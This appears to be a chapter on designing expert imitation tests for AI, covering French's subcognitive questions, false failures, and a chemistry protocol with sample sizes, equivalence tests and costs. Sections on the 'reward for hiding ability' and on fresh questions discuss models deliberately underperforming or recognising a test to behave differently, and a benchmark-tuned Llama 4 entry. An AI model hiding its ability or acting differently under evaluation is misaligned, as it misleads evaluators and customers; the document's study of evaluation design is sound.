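False failures have a long history in the debate about Turing's test. French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Its two philosophers can't define flight, so they certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and jets fail, as do bats and hummingbirds. French argues that Turing's test also detects only human intelligence, not intelligence in general, though he thinks any machine that passed would be intelligent.

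He also described questions that he expected to expose any machine that had not lived a human life. An interviewer might ask both parties to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or dry leaves as a hiding place. "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a cereal because it sounds faintly like words such as "ugly" and "blob", and no dictionary mentions that children hide in piles of leaves. The interviewer would collect ratings from other people beforehand, and whichever party came closer to their average would almost certainly be the human.

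Turney (2001) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a computer without a body could answer such questions appropriately. Recent models' success at small talk suggests that he was right about how much of human experience a machine can pick up without living it. But French's objection to the test doesn't depend on whether machines fail it. If a model rated "Flugblogs" as an excellent name for a cereal, the interviewer would learn that it was a machine, but not how well it knew chemistry.

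French argues that no clear line separates such questions from ordinary ones, so banning them would not fully solve the problem. Much of an expert's judgement also rests on associations that she can't put into words. "How nervous would you be about running this reaction on a hundred times the scale?" looks like a question about feelings, but an experienced chemist's unease may be the best warning available. The question is useful in an expert interview if the chemist checks whether the model has identified the danger, rather than only whether its rating is close to the human average.

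French moved further from imitation in later papers. French (2000) called even the standard test too hard and too centred on humans to be a reasonable test of machine intelligence, and French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, proposed that computers should interact with people instead of imitating them.

### Too fast, too broad or too accurate

A model can also fail because it is better than the confederate. Releasing both answers together hides its speed, but the style guide does not hide its ability to answer equally well on enzymes, polymers and crystals. Feigenbaum noticed this problem in 2003. He hoped that computers would one day go far beyond human experts. Such a computer would fail the test he had just proposed because, as he remarked, it would be "easily discernible from the elite human performer" by offering solutions and theories that no human had reached.

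By Microsoft's figures, this could happen within five cases. Suppose a doctor who knows the correct diagnoses gives the same hard cases to MAI-DxO and to a physician with a search engine. If their successes are independent, there is a 53% chance on any one case that only the system is right (0.83 × 0.64) and a 6% chance that only the physician is (0.17 × 0.36). If the doctor guesses that whichever of them solves more of five cases is the machine, and tosses a coin when they tie, she will be right 94% of the time, so the system would clearly fail an identification test even though it is the better diagnostician.

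The study has limits as evidence about medicine. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the cases were simulations and that the results did not establish an effect on patients. The journal cases were also public, so the underlying models may have seen some of them in training, although the similar score on the emergency cases makes it less likely that memory explains the whole advantage. But the argument about false failures requires only that a model can be more accurate than its confederate on some set of questions.

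### The reward for hiding ability

If a model is too good, its developer can improve its result by making the model worse. To match the physicians' 36%, a system that can solve 83% of the cases would have to misdiagnose 57% of those it could solve (1 − 0.36/0.83). Its wrong diagnoses would also have to be ones a physician might make. Turing's imaginary machine similarly paused for thirty seconds and got an addition wrong.

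Hayes and Ford complain that this turns the goal into building "an artificial con artist". A winning Loebner Prize program deliberately mistyped words, then backspaced and corrected them at human speed. They compare such tricks to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. People made progress with flight when they stopped copying birds, and Hayes and Ford think the most useful programs are often valuable because they are unlike people.

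Concealing a correct diagnosis makes the model less useful to customers, whereas giving up bullet points does not. The organisers can forbid deliberate errors but would struggle to enforce the rule, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an accidental one. It is better to choose a pass criterion that gives developers no reason to make the model worse.

### The human ceiling

Suppose graders would give the confederate 70 out of 100 and three models 50, 70 and 90. Interviewers should find the second model hardest to identify. They may recognise the first by its errors and the third by its lack of them. If they do so equally often, the worst and best models get the same result. As a developer improves a model, its result gets better until the model reaches the confederate's level, then gets worse.

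Hayes and Ford also object that an imitation test can't measure partial progress. If each answer has a 10% chance of giving the model away, an interviewer who hears 20 answers will catch it 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), even though nine tenths of its answers are convincing. Measures such as d′, which reflects how well interviewers can tell two parties apart, partly solve this. People's d′ for finding the AI fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5, so the newer model's answers were harder to identify, and this can be measured whether or not either model passes. But d′ doesn't measure which party is better. It would also fall if a developer added mistakes to a model that was far better than the confederate.

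Organisers could raise the test's ceiling by using a stronger confederate, replacing a general practitioner with a specialist and then with a team, but eventually they would run out of better humans. Quality verdicts let a grader prefer the model, so they don't penalise it for being better, as long as she can recognise the better answer. However, she may reject a correct solution to a problem if she has never seen one before.

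Microsoft could measure a score of 83% because each case came with a diagnosis to check the answers against. The calculation did not use the physicians' score. Chemists can sometimes check answers in the laboratory. If X and Y recommend different ways of making the alcohol, the chemist can try both and weigh the product of each.

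## A worked protocol with sample size and cost

The study below tests one model in synthetic organic chemistry. Running every reaction that X and Y propose would take too long, so the study has to rely mostly on chemists' verdicts, and it needs enough verdicts to distinguish skill from luck.

### The study from start to finish

1. The organisers enter the protocol in a public registry before the first interview.
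2. They recruit 123 chemists who have a PhD and currently work in synthesis: 41 interviewers, 41 confederates and 41 graders. Each gets two hours of practice with the software and the style guide.
3. Each interviewer holds 12 sessions in random order. Ten pair the model with a confederate, one pairs an older, weaker model with a confederate, and one pairs two confederates.
4. A computer assigns the letters X and Y at random and never pairs an interviewer with someone she knows or has already questioned.
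5. A session lasts two hours, with both conversations side by side, so each party gets a one-hour interview. The computer draws four topics from a list that covers the field. On each topic, the interviewer writes an opening question for both parties and two follow-ups for each.
6. Both parties follow the style guide, have five minutes per answer and may use search and chemical databases. Confederates work in a supervised room without AI. The software releases each pair of answers together, and a referee blocks questions about identity.
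7. The interviewer records whose answers she would rather have received. She then names the party more likely to be the machine, with her confidence and her reasons, even if she suspects that both are human.
8. Three graders read each transcript separately. They mark X and Y out of 100, flag dangerous advice and choose the better set of answers. The majority choice is the quality verdict.
9. The model passes if the 95% confidence interval for the share of quality verdicts in its favour lies entirely above 40%. The pass counts only if graders also prefer the confederate to the older model in at least 28 of 41 sessions.
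10. The organisers publish the result whether or not the model passes, along with every verdict and reason, the model's exact version and prompt, the confederates' qualifications and a sample of transcripts.

The first and last steps have a precedent. Segersven and Henttonen registered their hypothesis and analysis in advance, put the numerical data in a public repository and opened their interview software to other researchers.

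### How many sessions the study needs

The identification verdicts are the simplest place to start. Suppose that interviewers can really pick out the model 60% of the time, and the organisers want to tell this apart from the 50% that guessing would give. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when interviewers are only guessing (two-sided significance), and they want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (power). These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. The usual formula, which zarathucorp's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion* provides as an online calculator, then gives

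n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194 sessions

This assumes the sessions are independent, which would require 194 different interviewers. Zhao and colleagues could use each interviewer only once because they hired members of the public, but 194 chemists would be hard to find. If each chemist runs several sessions, her verdicts will tend to resemble each other, since a skilled interviewer is right more often in all of them. Ten verdicts from one chemist therefore carry less information than one verdict from each of ten chemists.

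*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains the standard correction, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965. It multiplies the number of sessions by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per interviewer and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts by the same interviewer. With ten sessions per interviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the study needs 194 × 1.9, or about 370 sessions.

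| Sessions per interviewer | Design effect | Sessions needed | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 194 | 194 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 272 | 55 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 369 | 37 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 563 | 29 |

Going from ten sessions each to 20 saves eight recruits but adds almost 200 sessions, so it is rarely worthwhile.

The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, since nobody has measured it for specialist interviewers. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines whom language models mention by name, found a much higher correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, so 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. With ten sessions per chemist, that correlation would raise the requirement from 370 to about 640. A small pilot would give a better guess. After the study, the organisers can calculate the uncertainty from the verdicts, using the clustered standard errors described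 in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

Verdicts also cluster by confederate, because one who writes oddly will mislead every interviewer she meets. The protocol needs no extra sessions for this because its claim covers only the 41 confederates recruited. A claim about all synthetic chemists would require treating those 41 as a sample. If each answered in ten test sessions and verdicts about the same confederate also correlated at 0.1, the design effect would rise to 2.8 and the number of sessions needed to about 540.

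### Why a non-significant result does not show equivalence

A study that finds no significant difference from chance may have been too small. Suppose interviewers can identify a model 75% of the time, but the organisers run only ten sessions. The result would differ significantly from guessing only if at least nine of the ten verdicts were right, and there is a 76% chance that fewer would be. If "no significant difference" counted as a pass, a developer could improve its chances by paying for fewer interviews.

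Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found that the same mistake is common in psychology. Of the 108 articles in one journal that contained the words "no effect", almost all drew that conclusion from a non-significant result.

In the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen decided in advance that the model would pass if the final verdicts did not differ significantly from chance, and it did. But with only 36 interviewers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct verdicts runs from about 35% to 68%, counting each undecided verdict as half correct. The result is therefore compatible with guessing, but also with interviewers being right two thirds of the time.

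In an equivalence test, the organisers first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and then try to show that the true difference is smaller. Lakens recommends two one-sided tests. With a margin of ten points either side of 50%, one test must reject the possibility that interviewers are right 60% of the time or more, and the other must reject the possibility that they are right 40% of the time or less. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between 40% and 60%.

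If interviewers are really guessing, the number of independent sessions for 80% power is

n = 0.5 × 0.5 × ((1.645 + 1.282) / 0.10)² ≈ 214

The 1.645 sets a 5% error rate for each test. The 1.282 leaves a 10% chance of missing on each side, or 20% in total. Multiplying by the design effect of 1.9 gives 407 sessions, which 41 interviewers can cover with ten each. That is where the protocol's 410 test sessions come from. The possible results are:

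| Correct identifications out of 410 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 233 or more | Interviewers do better than chance |
| 224 to 232 | Undecided |
| 187 to 223 | Interviewers are within ten points of chance |
| 178 to 186 | Undecided |
| 177 or fewer | Interviewers do worse than chance, so they notice a difference but misread it |

A much larger study could find that interviewers beat chance and are also within the margin.

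The margin matters as much as the number of sessions. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, point out that a claim of equivalence is meaningless if the margin is too wide and very hard to establish if it is too narrow. Halving the margin to five points would quadruple the number of sessions required, to about 1,630. The organisers also have to choose the margin before they see the data, or they could pick one that fits the result.

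*BEAGLE* (2026) used an equivalence test to assess whether people could tell real students' work from that of a system that simulates students. In the experiment, 71 people made 852 judgements, and 52.8% were right. The equivalence margin was a d′ of 0.3, which corresponds to about 56% accuracy for someone with no bias towards either answer. The result fell within this margin, with p = 0.038 for the closer of the two limits. But the calculation treated the judgements as independent, although each person made 12. If one person's judgements correlate at 0.1, the design effect is 2.1 and the p-value rises to about 0.11, which is too high to establish equivalence.

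### The pass criterion in numbers

The pass criterion uses quality verdicts, and it has only a lower limit because a model should not fail for being better than the confederates. Drug regulators call this a non-inferiority comparison. If quality verdicts cluster as much as identifications, the 95% interval extends about 6.7 points on either side of the result, so the model needs at least 192 of the 410 verdicts (46.8%) to pass. A model exactly as good as the confederates would pass about five times in six.

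Careless grading would make it easier for the model to pass. Graders who chose at random would prefer the model in about 205 sessions, which is comfortably enough. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns of the same problem in medicine, where an insensitive trial makes two drugs look more alike than they are. Its preferred remedy, where ethical, is to add a third group of patients given a placebo.

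The older model serves as a control in the interviews, as ELIZA did in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). In that study, GPT-4 could pass only if interviewers reliably identified ELIZA as a machine. The organisers choose a model that pilot graders have rated about ten points below the confederates. Graders who chose at random would prefer the confederate in 28 or more of the 41 control sessions less than 2% of the time. Graders with a 75% chance of preferring the confederate in each session would reach 28 almost 90% of the time.

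The flags for dangerous advice need a separate calculation because such advice may be rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that 299 answers without a failure are enough to reject a failure rate of 1% at the 5% level. If none of the model's 4,920 answers in the test sessions were dangerous, the organisers could reject any rate above about 1 in 1,600, provided that graders recognise dangerous advice and the answers are independent. The answers are not fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a hazard will probably repeat the mistake whenever the topic comes up.

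### Expert hours and money

Each session takes two and a half hours of the interviewer's time, including half an hour for her verdicts. It also takes two hours of each confederate's time and one hour of each of the three graders' time. Mercor, a company that hires specialists to train and evaluate AI systems, advertised $73.29 an hour in *Chemistry (PhD)* for chemists to write prompts and check models' answers, work similar to what the graders do here.

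| Work | Expert hours | Cost at $73.29 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing, 492 sessions | 1,230 | $90,100 |
| Answering, 41 confederates with 13 sessions each | 1,066 | $78,100 |
| Grading, three readers per transcript | 1,476 | $108,200 |
| Practice, 123 chemists | 246 | $18,000 |
| Total | 4,018 | $294,500 |

The total leaves out referees, supervised rooms, software, bonuses and the organisers' time. It also depends on the hourly rate. O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 19-2031.00* gives a median of $43.87 an hour for American chemists in 2025, which would lower the total to about $176,000. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor claims on its website an average of $86 an hour across all its fields, which would raise the total to about $346,000. Leading specialists would presumably charge far more.

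A smaller study could collect only the identification verdicts. The 370 sessions needed to detect 60% accuracy would take 1,665 hours of interviewing and answering and cost about $122,000. This study would have no controls and would not show whose chemistry was better.

### Why the design ranks models poorly

These figures are for one model against human experts. Comparing two models by how often interviewers mistake them for the human takes far more sessions. Suppose that the true rates are 45% and 50%. The normal approximation for two proportions, which the software library *evalci* (2026) uses to plan comparisons between models, gives

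n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 sessions per model

This is about eight times the original 194. Halving the gap from ten points to five quadruples the required sample size, and estimating two uncertain rates instead of comparing one with a known 50% doubles it again. A test session costs about $550 including grading, so the comparison would cost roughly $860,000 per model.

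Clustering is less of a problem if every interviewer interviews both models equally often. A skilled interviewer then lowers both models' rates, so her skill largely cancels out of the difference. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about prompts that go to every model. If the cancellation were complete and the correlation were 0.1, about 1,400 sessions per model would be enough.

A leaderboard of ten models would still need about 14,000 sessions. It would also involve 45 pairwise comparisons, two or three of which would look significant by chance if all the models were equal. *evalci* corrects for this, but the strictest threshold in its correction more than doubles the number of sessions needed. Even Arena, with more than 27,000 votes for its leader, could barely separate its top ten.

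### Cheaper ways to interview

Choosing better interviewers is a less expensive way to get a reliable result than adding sessions. If the chemists could identify the model 70% of the time instead of 60%, 47 independent sessions would be enough to detect a difference from chance, rather than 194. Kaur similarly argues that in safety tests, the value of a clean result depends on how much results differ between safe and unsafe models, not just on the number of trials. Organisers could use a pilot with the older model to select interviewers who are good at finding its mistakes.

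The interviewer could also be a language model. In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o question six models. GPT-4o reworded problems from existing benchmarks, pointed out mistakes without giving away the answer, and asked follow-up questions. They estimated that it did these tasks correctly about 90% of the time.

In the interviews, feedback reversed the models' first-attempt ranking on competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved 30% of the problems at its first attempt, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B solved 25%. After two rounds of feedback, Llama had reached 55% and Qwen 48%. The link between longer answers and higher scores also weakened as the interviews went on. Repeated interviews gave steadier scores on factual science questions but more variable ones on mathematics, mainly because feedback sometimes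 helped a model solve a hard problem and sometimes did not.

These models are all from 2024 or earlier, and a current model would surely make a better interviewer. But Kim and colleagues included no human experts, and their mathematics problems had known answers, whereas the interviewer in the chemistry study would have to recognise a good answer to an open question. Replacing the human interviewers would save $90,000, less than a third of the total. A model interviewer is probably most useful before the study, for testing the software, training confederates and finding topics on which models and chemists differ.

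Organisers can also reuse transcripts. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), 109 students each read 50 transcripts from an earlier Turing test, and about ten students judged each one. The students became more accurate as they read, even without feedback, and many switched from looking for formal grammar to looking for misused slang. Graders may change in the same way over 36 transcripts, which is a reason to give each of them a different random order.

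Graders can reuse the confederates' answers to test a new model. The new model answers the original opening questions, and graders compare its answers with the stored human ones. This costs at most $220 per session for grading and nothing for interviewing. It works only for the opening questions, because the follow-ups depended on the earlier model's answers, and only if the questions were not in the new model's training data.

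### Fresh questions and public versions

Kim and colleagues measured how much leaked questions can distort a result. They trained versions of a small model, OLMoE, on the mathematics problems they later used to test it. These versions scored 69% on the original problems but 12% after GPT-4o reworded them. Versions not trained on these problems fell from 8% to 5%.

In the chemistry study, interviewers write new questions for every session and base some of them on their own unpublished results. The developer's servers still receive each question, so the organisers should treat it as public once it is asked and finish the interviews before the developer can release an updated model. The organisers publish 82 transcripts, two from each interviewer, and share the rest only with researchers who agree not to post them online.

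The organisers must also test the product that customers get. When Meta entered its customised Llama 4 Maverick on the voting site, the rules did not specifically forbid this, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The protocol therefore bans any version tuned for the test. To enforce the ban, the organisers buy access through an ordinary customer account and do not tell the developer when the interviews will take place. They keep the style guide's exact wording sealed in the registry until the end, because a developer who knew it could train a model to recognise the test and behave differently.

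The registry also has to list every attempt. A model that graders prefer 40% of the time is just bad enough that it should fail. It has a 2.5% chance of passing one study by luck, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of 20 (1 − 0.975²⁰).
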